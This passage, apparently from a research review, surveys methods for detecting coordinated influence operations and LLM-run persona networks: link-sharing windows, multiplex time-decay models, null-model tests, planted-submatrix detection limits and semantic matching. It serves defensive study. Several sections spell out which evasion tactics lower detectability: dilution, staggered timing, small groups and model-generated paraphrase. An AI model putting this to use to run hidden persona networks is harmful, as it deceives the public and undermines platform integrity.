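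The best version had a mean AUC of about 0.75. It separated a Venezuelan operation's accounts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but its AUC for another Iranian operation was 0.34, worse than guessing, because that operation's accounts looked less coordinated than ordinary ones. These scores exclude the quiet accounts that the rules had removed.

### Coordinated link sharing

Two people who post the same article on the same day may read the same newspaper. Shared interest is a poor explanation if they post it within ten seconds of each other and do the same with the next twenty articles. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues used this idea to study "coordinated link sharing" around the 2018 and 2019 Italian elections, linking accounts only if both shared the same URL within a short time. Pacheco and colleagues treat the method as a special case of their pipeline, with URLs as the items.

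Suppose the window is 30 seconds and four Facebook pages post the same link at 12:00:00, 12:00:10, 12:00:25 and 12:04:00. The method connects the first three pages and leaves out the fourth. A single match is weak evidence of coordination, so researchers look for pairs of pages that match on many links.

Deciding how short the window should be is difficult. Researchers can estimate it from the data, and *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* (2023) describes a measure that uses the number of seconds between successive shares of a URL. Any window will catch some innocent accounts. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) warns that under such definitions "accounts may coordinate unintentionally". For example, followers of the same breaking-news account could easily share a link within the same window.

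A short time window also misses an operation that spreads its shares over an afternoon. *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* therefore looked for matching text in posts, including the description that appears under a link, and so found coordinated posts spread over a longer period.

### A separate layer for each kind of action

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the fixed window with a gradual discount. They also built a separate network, or layer, for each modality: hashtags, retweets, mentions and links. Within a layer, the strength of the tie between accounts u and v is

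w(u,v) = Σₖ Σ_Δt e^(−βΔt) ÷ (nₖ − 1)

The first sum runs over every item k that both accounts used, and nₖ is the number of accounts that used item k. The second sum runs over the time gaps Δt from one account's use of the item to the other's next use. The parameter β sets how quickly the evidence weakens as the gap grows.

The factor 1/(n − 1) comes from Mark Newman's work on scientific co-authorship, where a paper with two authors is better evidence of collaboration than one with 200. It gives popular links much less weight. Before any discount for time, the link with three sharers contributes 1/2 and the link with 600 contributes 1/599, or about 0.0017.

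Suppose that β is 0.1 per minute. A gap of five minutes multiplies the contribution by 0.61, and a gap of an hour multiplies it by 0.0025. Sharing the rare link an hour apart adds about 0.0012 to the tie between two accounts, roughly as much as sharing the popular link five minutes apart. Repeated co-actions add up, so a pair can also build a strong tie over several weeks.

Each layer has its own β, since people may repost within minutes but take up a hashtag over days. Iannucci and colleagues need no labelled accounts to choose these values. For each layer, they try a range of values and keep the one that divides the layer most clearly into groups. They measure this by modularity, which compares the density of ties inside groups with the density expected in a random network.

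The last step uses a community-detection method, the Leiden algorithm, to find groups of accounts with strong ties to one another. The algorithm searches all four layers at once without adding them together. It puts every account into some group, including ordinary users, so an analyst still has to decide which groups deserve attention.

### How it compares with earlier methods

Iannucci and colleagues tested 20 methods, including their own, on 26 labelled datasets that mix accounts from a known operation with ordinary accounts. For methods that return several groups, they reported the F1 score of the group that best matched the operation. This makes those methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because an analyst facing a new operation would not know which group to choose.

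The results varied widely with the operation and the modality:

| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Time-aware retweets (one layer) | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Thailand | Near-identical text | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Thailand | Same hashtag within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ghana | Time-aware model, four layers | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Ghana | Same sequence of hashtags | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

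Over all 26 datasets, however, the highest median F1 was 0.39, from an earlier method that links accounts that use the same hashtag within five minutes of each other. The time-aware retweet layer had a median of 0.34 (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*). Even with the best of the 20 methods, half of the operations scored below 0.4.

The four-layer model did best on a different measure, weighted precision, with an average rank of 3.12 out of 20. An earlier method that looks for synchronised mentions was close behind at 3.38, and it ranked first when Iannucci and colleagues averaged ranks over all six measures. Weighted precision is the average precision of the groups in which the operation's accounts end up. Accounts in a group of their own are excluded from the average, so a method can score well while missing much of the operation. Iannucci and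 colleagues note that the best group from the four-layer model tended to have high precision but low recall. They suggest that combining layers can split a group that is intact in a single layer.

The time discount has better support. Methods that required a retweet within 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the original had average ranks of 12.87, 12.58 and 10.56 over all the measures, compared with 5.67 for the time-aware retweet layer. The comparison is imperfect because the older methods link an account to the author it reposts, while the new layer links accounts that repost the same tweet. Still, very short windows seem to have missed a lot of coordination.

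Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä later raised the median F1 to 0.62 with a method that scores each pair of accounts by a statistical test of their timing. This score came from the best of the many combinations they tried, which used only reposts, and they gave the method the number of the operation's accounts in the data. Its lead over the older methods would probably be smaller in an investigation where nobody knew the best combination or the number of accounts in advance.

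The main advantage of the four-layer model is that an analyst can use it without knowing how an operation coordinates. A method that counted shared retweets, for instance, failed on the Iranian operations. A single layer may do better if the analyst already knows which type of coordination to look for.

### Dilution

Dilution means hiding shared activity among irrelevant activity. Suppose two personas share the same ten links and do nothing else, so their cosine similarity is 1 if every item has equal weight. Each then reposts 90 unrelated posts, none of them in common. If the detector puts links and reposts into one list, only 10 of each account's 100 items match and the similarity falls to 0.10. If it keeps them in separate layers, the similarity for reposts is 0 but the similarity for links is still 1.

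Irrelevant activity also creates misleading ties, because every repost connects a persona to strangers who reposted the same thing. In a network that merges all kinds of action, these random ties may obscure the real group. Giving each kind of action its own layer keeps repost ties out of the layer for shared links, where the group remains visible.

This protection works only when the irrelevant items are in a different layer. If the 90 irrelevant items were also links, the cosine similarity in the link layer would fall to 0.10 as well. The tie strength in the time-aware model would not fall, because the model calculates it as a sum without dividing by an account's total activity. But the random ties to strangers would then appear in the link layer too.

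Some evidence suggests that merging modalities loses information even when nobody is trying to hide. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal coordinated online behavior* that keeping them apart preserved structures that merged and single-modality networks often lost, although not every modality added new information.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä combined the evidence from seven modalities into a single score for each pair of accounts. In theory, combining M modalities with equally strong and independent evidence should reduce the signal needed for detection by a factor of √M. But in the real data, a typical pair had co-acted in only one or two of the seven, and different parts of an operation used different modalities. One search method had a median F1 between 0.02 and 0.39 on the combined scores, depending on the model of chance behaviour and how the evidence was combined.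 Its median F1 was between 0.37 and 0.69 on single modalities where the theory predicted easy detection. This comparison favours the single modalities because it excludes those where detection should be hard.

Neither result shows how well separate layers would resist an operator who diluted on purpose. Iannucci and colleagues simulated several timing patterns but not dilution.

### What a persona network still has to share

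A network's operators still have to post links to a website if they want to send readers there, or use a hashtag if they want it to trend, even when their personas all write differently.

A software toolkit by Timothy Graham and colleagues, which *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes, looks for five kinds of co-action on Twitter. Text generation affects only two of them directly:

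| Co-action | If every account writes its own text |
|---|---|
| Reposting the same post | No direct effect |
| Sharing the same link | No direct effect |
| Replying to the same post | No direct effect |
| Posting identical text | Disappears |
| Posting similar text | Weakens, depending on how the software measures similarity |

The text-matching method that scored 0.46 on the Thailand dataset belongs in the last row. It compares the characters in two posts and links them if the similarity is at least 0.7. It would find far fewer matches if a model wrote each post from scratch.

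In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues conjectured that posts paraphrased with a tool such as GPT-2, an early language model, would still carry the same hashtags. In tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that had used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags in one day. On the day they illustrate, the largest group had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence. Pacheco and colleagues cite the app as an example of software that posts paraphrased text for its users.

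The hashtags revealed the group, as predicted, but the case is not good evidence about persona networks because the app posted on behalf of users who may well have been real supporters of gun control. The app may also have kept the hashtags in a fixed order, which a language model writing each post separately might not do. Shared hashtags are therefore likely to remain useful for linking accounts for longer than shared hashtag sequences.

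Matching accounts by their images has a similar weakness. Pacheco and colleagues compared the colours of pictures in tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and matched 59 uploads that differed slightly in brightness and cropping. The comparison would not work if every persona posted a newly generated image.

A campaign's accounts can also become harder to detect when real users adopt its hashtag. Suppose 200 personas in a dataset of a million accounts launch a hashtag, and 50,000 real users then take it up. The hashtag's inverse-document-frequency weight falls from 8.5 to 3.0, and the factor 1/(n − 1) becomes about 250 times smaller. Restricting the analysis to the hours before the hashtag spread would recover much of the signal, if analysts can identify those hours.

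An influence operation that aims to make an opinion look common doesn't need to amplify particular content. Each persona can argue for the opinion in a different conversation, without using a link, hashtag or repost. A coordination network built from shared items would not connect these accounts, because they share only the argument.

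## Telling coordinated timing from chance

Two accounts can post the same link within a minute of each other by chance. Before treating the match as evidence of coordination, an investigator needs to know how often such matches would happen if the accounts acted independently. Several reasonable ways of estimating this give very different answers.

### Why unconnected accounts act together

The simplest reason unconnected accounts post at the same time is the news. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) compared posting times on several Telegram channels and found that activity on all of them peaked around large missile strikes and diplomatic announcements. The channels were probably reacting to the same events rather than following a common schedule.

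Shared daily habits also make close timing more likely by chance. Suppose two strangers each repost the same tweet once on the same day. If each is equally likely to do so at any minute of the day, the chance that their reposts fall within ten minutes of each other is 1.4%. If both use the platform only between six and ten in the evening, the chance is 8.2%.

A very active account posts at nearly the same time as almost every other account. If it uses a hashtag every ten minutes all day, every other use of that hashtag falls within five minutes of one of its posts.

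Like-minded people can produce even closer matches. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread*, a study of COVID-19 misinformation, connected 1,390 Facebook entities, such as pages and groups, that had shared the same links within 71 seconds of one another. It cautions that these ties do not necessarily indicate explicit coordination and may come from highly mobilised communities whose members watch the news and each other.

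A stricter time window can miss coordination, because some operations work more slowly than others. *Setting the clock* tested windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 known operations. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria operations, groups made up mostly of the operation's accounts appeared in over 80% of windows, even short ones. In the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, such groups hardly ever appeared in short windows. Longer windows revealed slower coordination but also included more ordinary users who had reposted the same content.

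Some operations may barely synchronise. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* examined link sharing and found little or no coordination at short timescales in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns it dates to 2019. A Russian campaign it dates to 2020 had more short-timescale coordination than any other in the data.

### Two ways to define chance

A null model describes statistically how accounts would behave if they acted independently. The investigator simulates that behaviour many times and counts how often the simulated accounts' timing matches at least as closely as the real accounts' timing did. The p-value is the proportion of simulations in which this happens, so a p-value of 0.01 means that independent accounts would match this closely about once in 100 simulations.

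Silva and colleagues use a null model of what accounts share. It starts from a list of every use of an item, with accounts in one column and items in the other. Shuffling the item column preserves how active each account is and how popular each item is, but removes any connection between particular accounts and items. A full shuffle takes too much computation, so they approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. For the two equally similar pairs from the Cuban operation, one p-value is below 0.01 and the other is above 0.9. The null model ignores timing and topics, so two football fans who share football links will look more alike than chance predicts.

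Real accounts can also provide the baseline. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined a claim that thirteen states had coordinated their influence operations with one another. They added ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics on the same dates, then tested whether ties between two states' operations were stronger than ties between the corresponding ordinary accounts. None of their 197 tests was significant. For example, operations from Egypt and the UAE appeared connected to one from Qatar through retweets and replies, but the p-values were 0.49 and 0.44. The states could still have coordinated in ways these tests would miss, but the ties originally cited as evidence were not significantly stronger than those among ordinary users.

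### Testing one pair of accounts

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä apply the same reasoning to timing in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. Their test needs no time window. Suppose two accounts repost the same tweet three minutes apart:

1. Measure the gap. For each action by one account on the item, take the time until the other account's next action on it, if there is one. Do this in both directions and average the results. With one repost each, the mean gap is three minutes.
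2. Simulate chance. Give both accounts new, random times for their actions on the item, following a null model, and measure the mean gap again. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Calculate the p-value. If r of the 100 replicates have a mean gap no longer than the real one, then p = (r + 1) ÷ 101. With r = 4, p is about 0.05. The added 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which 100 replicates could not justify.
4. Combine the items that the two accounts share. Simply multiplying their p-values would exaggerate the evidence, because a product of many numbers below 1 is always small. Fisher's method allows for this by comparing the product with what the same number of independent p-values would give by chance. Three items with p = 0.05 give a combined p-value of about 0.006, while the plain product would be 0.000125.
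5. Convert the combined p-value into a score, Y = −ln p − 1.

A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 3.61, a p-value of 0.37 gives roughly 0, and a p-value of 1 gives −1. If two accounts act independently and the null model is right, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One shared item can contribute at most 3.62, the score when no replicate matches the real gap. Two accounts that never act on the same item have no p-value, and the method gives them a score of 0.

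The test assumes that both accounts acted on the item and considers only when they did so. It would therefore miss a pair that shared suspiciously many of the same obscure links, unless they also shared them close together in time. The null model of Silva and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it considers which items the accounts shared but not when they shared them.

### Four null models for timing

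Everything depends on how the second step draws the random times. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä compare four methods:

| Null model | Where the random times come from | What it puts down to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Evenly spaced points between the first and last action of that type in the data | Almost nothing except the period that the data cover |
| Uniform-account | Evenly spaced points between the account's own first and last actions | Two accounts being active in the same months or years |
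| Account-activity | The same date, with a new hour that fits the account's habits on that weekday | Two accounts keeping similar hours |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts acted on that item | Everyone reacting while an item is popular |

Suppose 1,000 people repost a breaking-news tweet, spread evenly over an hour, and two of them repost it within two minutes of each other. Under the item-virality model, the chance that a given pair would match this closely is about 7%. Under a model that spreads reposts uniformly over a year, it is roughly 1 in 130,000, so the pair would almost certainly get the maximum score for an item.

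The item-virality model has its own weakness, which is that it gives no weight to rare links, some of the best evidence in a coordination network. If two accounts share an obscure link five seconds apart and nobody else in the data shares it, the model draws new times from only those two times, so every simulated gap is either zero or five seconds. None is longer than the real gap, so p is 1 and the score is −1, the lowest possible. Many posts and links in the test data had exactly two users, because the data contain only a sample of ordinary accounts.

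None of the four accounts for both personal habits and the popularity of an item. A combined model would be more realistic, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä warn that it might also treat real coordination as chance.

### Finding a group among thousands of accounts

A dataset of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs. If all the accounts acted independently, testing every pair for coordinated timing would produce about 500,000 p-values below 0.01 by chance. A coordinated group of 50 accounts contains only 1,225 pairs. A list of all pairs below that threshold would therefore consist almost entirely of coincidences, even if it included every coordinated pair.

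But the coincidences are scattered over the whole population, while the 1,225 real pairs all come from the same 50 accounts. In a table of scores with a row and a column for every account, the raised scores of those 50 would form a square block in one corner if they were listed first. In practice, nobody knows which accounts to list first, so the block is hidden. Statisticians call finding it the planted-submatrix problem and have studied it for years, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä believe they are the first to apply the results to coordination.

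The problem has three parameters: the number of accounts in the data (n), the number in the group (k), and the signal strength (μ), which is the mean score of pairs inside the group. A signal of 0 means the group's timing looks no different from chance. In the model used to derive the results, half of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.25 when μ is 1, compared with a quarter of independent pairs.

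There are three regimes:

- Detection is impossible if μ is below the information boundary. However much computing power is available, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the group add up to at least 0.34.
- It is hard if μ is above that boundary but too low for the fast tests considered in the paper.
- It is easy if at least one of those fast tests can detect the group.

For a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts, the boundaries are:

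- information boundary: √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) = √(2 × 5.30 ÷ 49) ≈ 0.47
- spectral boundary: √n ÷ (k − 1) = 100 ÷ 49 ≈ 2.04

Signals between 0.47 and 2.04 are therefore in the hard regime. One method is to add up the scores inside every possible group of 50 and take the highest total. The paper proves that this works for large populations once μ exceeds a boundary, here about 0.66. Between 0.47 and 0.66, there is no proof either way. Even where the method works, there are roughly 10^135 possible groups, so no computer could finish the search.

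The spectral test is fast. It assigns each account a weight, with high weights going to accounts that have high scores among themselves. The largest eigenvalue of the score table measures how well the best set of weights does this. If all 10,000 accounts are independent, this eigenvalue is close to 2√n, or 200. The hidden group adds structure of strength μ(k − 1), or 49μ. Once that exceeds √n, or 100, the largest eigenvalue rises to about 49μ + 10,000 ÷ (49μ), which is more than 200. At μ = 3, it is about 215. The accounts with the largest weights are then the suspects.

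An even simpler test adds up all 50 million scores and checks whether the total is too high. For a group of 50, it would need a signal of about 5.8, so the spectral test is better. The sum test is better for groups larger than about 140.

In this example, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests fail. If a widely used conjecture in computer science is true, no fast test can succeed below the sum test's boundary for groups of at least √n accounts, here 100. Someone could still find a better fast method for smaller groups.

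Both boundaries depend heavily on the size of the group, and the fast tests also depend heavily on the size of the population. Applying the paper's approximate formulas to other cases gives:

| Accounts in the data | Accounts in the group | Information boundary | Signal needed for a fast test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
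| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.64 | 20.4 |

No score reaches the last figure in practice, because Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cap every score at 20 to keep a few extreme pairs from dominating the result.

Combining several modalities can make up for a weak signal in each. The earlier factor of √M comes from adding the scores of M modalities, which multiplies the signal by M but the random variation only by √M. With four independent, equally strong modalities, the boundaries for 50 accounts among 10,000 would halve to about 0.23 and 1.02. A group with a signal of 1.2 in each modality would then be easy to detect from all four together, even though it would be hard to detect from any one.

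### Results on 26 known operations

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tested their method on the 26 operations from the earlier benchmark of 20 methods by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues. They used seven modalities: hashtags, links, mentions, replies to the same post, replies to the same account, reposts of the same post, and reposts of the same account. Each operation has a layer for each modality in which its accounts were active enough, plus a pooled layer, for a total of 199 layers across all operations. They measured μ from the known members of each operation and compared it with the boundaries.

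| Null model | Layers in the easy regime | Typical mean score, ordinary pairs | Mean score, operation's pairs | Median F1 of the spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The same operation can be easy or impossible to detect depending on which null model defines chance. For single modalities, all four null models gave the same detection regime only 22% of the time. The models that attribute more to chance describe ordinary users better, giving them mean scores closer to zero, but they also remove much of the operation's signal.

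Even small errors in a null model add up. A mean score of 0.005 over 50 million pairs gives a total of 250,000, while the standard deviation of the total under the theory is only about 7,100. A test that added up all the scores would therefore give a positive result even if the data contained no operation. The theoretical boundaries assume a perfectly accurate null model, so they should be read as optimistic.

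The spectral method reached its best median F1, 0.62, on reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model. It beat all 20 earlier methods in 10 of the 28 combinations of modality and null model.

The regimes predicted success fairly well. Median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in easy layers, depending on the null model, and never above 0.04 in hard and impossible layers. Even in easy layers, median recall was only 0.34 to 0.38, so about two-thirds of an operation's accounts typically went undetected. The boundaries between regimes also concern only whether a group's existence can be detected, which is easier than identifying its members.

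Under the account-activity model, the spectral method still found more of the operation's accounts than random selection would in 18 of 51 "impossible" layers. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the mathematics assumes that every pair has a p-value and that the group's p-values follow a particular distribution. Real data satisfy neither assumption, so the label "impossible" is only approximate.

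An investigator cannot measure μ this way for an unknown operation, because it requires the list of members. The boundaries are more useful for judging a negative result. If a search of 10,000 accounts finds nothing, the investigator can say that a tightly synchronised group of 200 would probably have shown up, but a group of 20 might not have.

### Dense groups that are not the operation

The most important result in practice may be that suspicious-looking groups were easy to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä checked each result with a permutation test, which shuffles the scores among the pairs, reruns the search, and compares the real result with 100 shuffled ones. For the spectral method, the real data were significantly more structured than the shuffled data in 93% to 96% of layers, depending on the null model. These layers included almost all of those in which the method had failed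 to find the operation.

Shuffling scatters the high scores evenly over the network, but ordinary users' high scores tend to cluster, for example among people who follow the same news. A significant result therefore shows only that the data contain some close-knit group. In the pooled layers, the spectral method picked out mostly ordinary accounts. Median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, even though pairs in the selected groups had a mean score 1.5 to 3.8 times that of pairs in the actual operations.

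Some of those ordinary accounts may have been coordinating. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which describes the 26 datasets, gives the example of an operation that uses a popular hashtag such as #crypto. The comparison accounts could then include a spammer's network promoting cryptocurrency, and if a detector found that network, it would be counted as a false positive. That might explain some of the low precision, but nobody has checked how much.

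### How the data favour the simplest null models

Oddly, the two crudest null models recovered the operations best. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that this is an artefact of the benchmark. One possible cause is that platforms catch the operations that do the least to hide their timing. Another is how researchers collected the comparison accounts.

Seckin and colleagues looked for accounts that had used an operation's hashtags on the same dates and took up to 100 of their posts from those dates. For the operation's own accounts, they had complete timelines, which could span years. They warn about this mismatch and suggest selecting accounts with similar periods of activity.

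This mismatch affects the scores from the uniform-account model. If two comparison accounts, whose collected posts all fall within the same ten hours, share a link an hour apart, the chance of a gap that short is 19%, which gives a score of about 0.7. If two of the operation's accounts also share a link an hour apart but have three-year timelines, the probability is below 1 in 10,000, and they almost certainly get the maximum score of 3.62. The model can therefore separate the two types of account partly by how much of their history the researchers collected.

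This makes the F1 of 0.62 hard to interpret. Some of that score presumably reflects real coordination, since the repost layer also had the strongest mean signal of any single modality under the account-activity model, which this problem affects less. But a platform with complete histories for all its users should not expect the same improvement. A fair test would need comparison accounts with equally long timelines, or operation accounts with their timelines shortened to match.

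### Why combining modalities helped less than expected

In theory, pooling seven equally informative modalities should lower the boundaries by a factor of about 2.6, but the actual gain was much smaller. Pooling put between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations in the easy regime, but every one of them was already easy in at least one modality alone.

In a typical operation, pairs had p-values in an average of only 1.34 of the seven modalities. By the same square-root rule, combining these would lower the boundaries by a factor of about 1.16 at most. Different parts of an operation also used different modalities, so combining them averaged a strong signal with weaker ones.

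Pooling the modalities made the conclusions less dependent on the choice of null model. All four null models agreed on the regime of 65% of operations in the pooled layer. But most of the accounts that stood out in that layer did not belong to the operation, so an investigator would do better to examine each modality separately as well.

### What follows for networks of personas

None of these tests involved accounts run by language models, so applying their results to persona networks requires inference. The mathematics depends on how many accounts act together, how closely they do so, and how many other accounts are in the data, not on who or what writes the posts.

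Spreading actions out lowers μ. If each persona acts at a time that fits its supposed daily routine, there will be few coincidences beyond those the account-activity model predicts. If the personas respond to popular posts while everyone else is responding to them, there will be few beyond those the item-virality model predicts. This can make detection much less accurate. In *TeleTwin*, a detector of synchronised posting had an AUC of 0.95 when the synthetic channels posted together and 0.43 when their posts were staggered.

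Detecting a small group also requires a stronger signal. When a group shrinks from 200 accounts to 20, the signal that a fast test requires rises about fifteenfold, from 0.36 to 5.26. Language models make personas easier to create. If operators use these personas to run larger synchronised groups, the groups could therefore be easier to detect. A few dozen well-maintained personas would be much harder to find by timing alone.

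Weak evidence of coordinated timing accumulates over repeated matches. If two personas share 100 items over several months and the timing of each match has a p-value of 0.3, no single match is remarkable, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.026. However, ordinary accounts with the same interests also share many items over several months, so any slight error in the null model accumulates for them too.

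Investigators can improve their chances of detecting a group by narrowing the population before they look at timing, for example to a topic, a set of links, or accounts created in the same period. For a group of 50 accounts, narrowing the population from a million accounts to 10,000 lowers the signal that the spectral test needs from 20.4 to 2.04. The gain is smaller if the filter also removes members of the group. If it removes 30 of the 50, the required signal rises to 5.26.

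## Matching posts by meaning and by writing style

Personas that argue for the same opinion make similar points, and perhaps write in a similar style, even when they post in separate conversations, at ordinary hours and without a common link or hashtag.

### From copied text to shared meaning

The simplest test looks for identical text. Software converts each post into a short code, called a hash, and flags accounts whose posts have the same hash. This is fast enough for millions of posts, but a single changed letter produces a different hash. Near-duplicate matching tolerates small edits because it measures how many words or characters two posts share. Neither test would catch a post that a model has written from scratch.

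Copying is still common. According to Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, only 10% of posts from the inauthentic accounts the company tracked in 2026 contained original content. The share was 72% in a small set of outlier accounts, which supplied much of the material for the rest. Copy-matching therefore probably remains useful, although these are a contractor's own counts.

To match posts by meaning, researchers use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Developers train the model on pairs of sentences until those with similar meanings get similar embeddings. They also train multilingual models on translations. Researchers then compare two embeddings using cosine similarity, as they do with two accounts' lists of links.

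Suppose an account posts "The new port tax will close half our fishing boats by winter." One account copies it word for word, and another paraphrases it as "Half the local fleet won't survive this harbour levy past autumn." A third posts a Spanish translation. A fourth disagrees, posting "The new port tax will save half our fishing boats by winter." The table compares each post with the original, using invented embeddings of only three numbers. The original's embedding is (6, 3, 2).

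| Post | Shared words, as a share of all different words in the two posts | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | (6, 3, 2) | 1.00 |
| Translation | 0% | (6, 2, 3) | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 10% | (3, 6, 2) | 0.82 |
| Disagreement | 85% | (6, 3, −2) | 0.84 |

For the paraphrase, the calculation is (6×3 + 3×6 + 2×2) ÷ (7×7) = 40 ÷ 49 = 0.82, where 7 is the length of each list as a vector, √(6² + 3² + 2²).

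Word overlap finds the copy but misses the translation and almost misses the paraphrase. The embeddings match all three, but they also put the disagreeing post slightly closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Real embeddings often have this problem, because two posts on the same subject can score as similar even if one word reverses the meaning. A separate classifier could check which side each post takes, though it would also make mistakes.

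### Choosing a threshold and a time window

The similarity threshold is the score above which two posts count as a match. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the copy and the translation but misses the paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.7 adds the paraphrase but also the post that disagrees, and no threshold keeps the paraphrase without also keeping that post.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 793,000 videos about the US presidential election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024. They transcribed the speech, removed punctuation, links and very common words, and discarded texts of fewer than four words because short texts give unreliable scores. They then linked users whose texts had a similarity of at least 0.7 and appeared within a day of each other.

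The time window limits which posts the software compares. Without one, 793,000 videos would make about 314 billion pairs. A one-day window leaves roughly 10 billion if the videos are spread evenly over the two months. As with shared links, a longer window would catch slower coordination but also more coincidences. The window's length seems to matter more than whether windows overlap. For reposts, *Setting the clock* found that overlapping windows had almost the same precision and recall as separate ones.

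Comparing transcripts did not reveal any group that looked coordinated, but comparing hashtags did. Luceri and colleagues looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, and found 68 in August whose usernames all began with the same candidate's name. Many of those accounts had posted identical videos with identical audio, so their transcripts should have matched. They suspect that comparing transcripts failed because TikTok users routinely reuse and remix each other's material. If so, matches between ordinary users probably hid the group. Without a list of the true members, Luceri and colleagues could not measure recall.

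### Why agreement is weaker evidence than a shared link

People who read the same news often say similar things about it. Suppose that 30% of people commenting on a budget say it will hurt pensioners. Two strangers among them would both say so about 9% of the time. Even if every persona in an operation made this point, two personas would be only about 11 times as likely to both make it as two strangers.

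By contrast, if three of 1,000 accounts have shared an obscure link, the chance that two random accounts both shared it is about 1 in 170,000. If every persona in an operation shares such a link, two personas are about 170,000 times as likely to match as two random accounts.

Political opinions are correlated, so multiplying the evidence from each topic on which two accounts agree would overstate the total. Someone who thinks the budget will hurt pensioners, for example, probably also has predictable views on taxes and hospitals. More specific matches are better evidence. Two accounts that make the same unusual factual mistake are more likely to have a common source than two that both dislike a tax.

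When Luceri and colleagues linked TikTok users who had replied to the same people, they found a group that illustrates the problem. Its members often answered political opponents, used some of the same hashtags and stated their allegiance in their biographies. But they did not synchronise their posts, their profiles had nothing notable in common, and their video transcripts were not especially repetitive, so they were apparently just committed partisans.

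### PromptPasta

"Copypasta" is internet slang for a block of text that people copy and paste. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that sells online-threat monitoring, uses its title for the AI equivalent, in which a language model produces many versions of the same message. It describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that mostly promoted the second Trump administration, but does not identify the operator.

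The wording varied from post to post, but several things stayed much the same:

- Posts about a given person tended to express the same sentiment with the same adjectives. For example, they often called the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, both "honest" and "transparent".
- The accounts posted only replies to accounts outside the network, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post.
- The replies contained no images or links to outside websites.
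- Most accounts had creation dates in common with others, and a few shared a profile picture.
- Almost all activity took place on weekdays, between about 8 am and 8 pm Eastern time.

Only the first of these is about meaning. Alethea's software detected coordination mainly from account attributes and posting behaviour, and the company reports that the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to detect. Alethea published no similarity scores and did not compare the accounts with genuine admirers of Leavitt, who might well use the same two adjectives. The case is therefore better evidence for combining signals than for relying on similar meaning.

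The accounts did not always agree with each other either. After the US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a cluster of about 140 accounts split, some defending the decision and others attacking it. The network also posted both praise and criticism of the broadcaster Rachel Maddow, in at least one case from the same account. Alethea attributes this to the model echoing wider online opinion instead of following a fixed script. A detector that grouped accounts by position would have separated members of this network.

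Alethea has a commercial interest in such findings. Its follow-up, *AI-Driven Bot Network Targets Pharmaceutical Brands* (2025), reported at least 75 more accounts and presented them as a threat to an industry that could buy its services. Independent evidence is therefore important, and the Bot Blocker project, also known as antibot4navalny, provides some. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* describes the project's study of more than 1,360 fake X accounts. The article credits Clemson University and Alethea with first detecting the network, and Alethea also treats it as the same network.

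Bot Blocker found that about 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a person to type. These findings support Alethea's conclusion that the network was automated, but they do not test the claim that particular groups of similar posts came from a single prompt.

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), the earlier Clemson study, covered at least 686 accounts that also posted only replies and supported Trump. These accounts had appeared at a steady rate since January 2024, so most of them are probably not among Bot Blocker's. The studies may describe successive parts of one operation, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

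### Detectors of machine-written text

Semantic matching compares posts with each other, whereas a machine-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a given text. Statistical detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Binoculars, for example, compares the predictions of two models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Short posts are difficult for both types because they contain little text.

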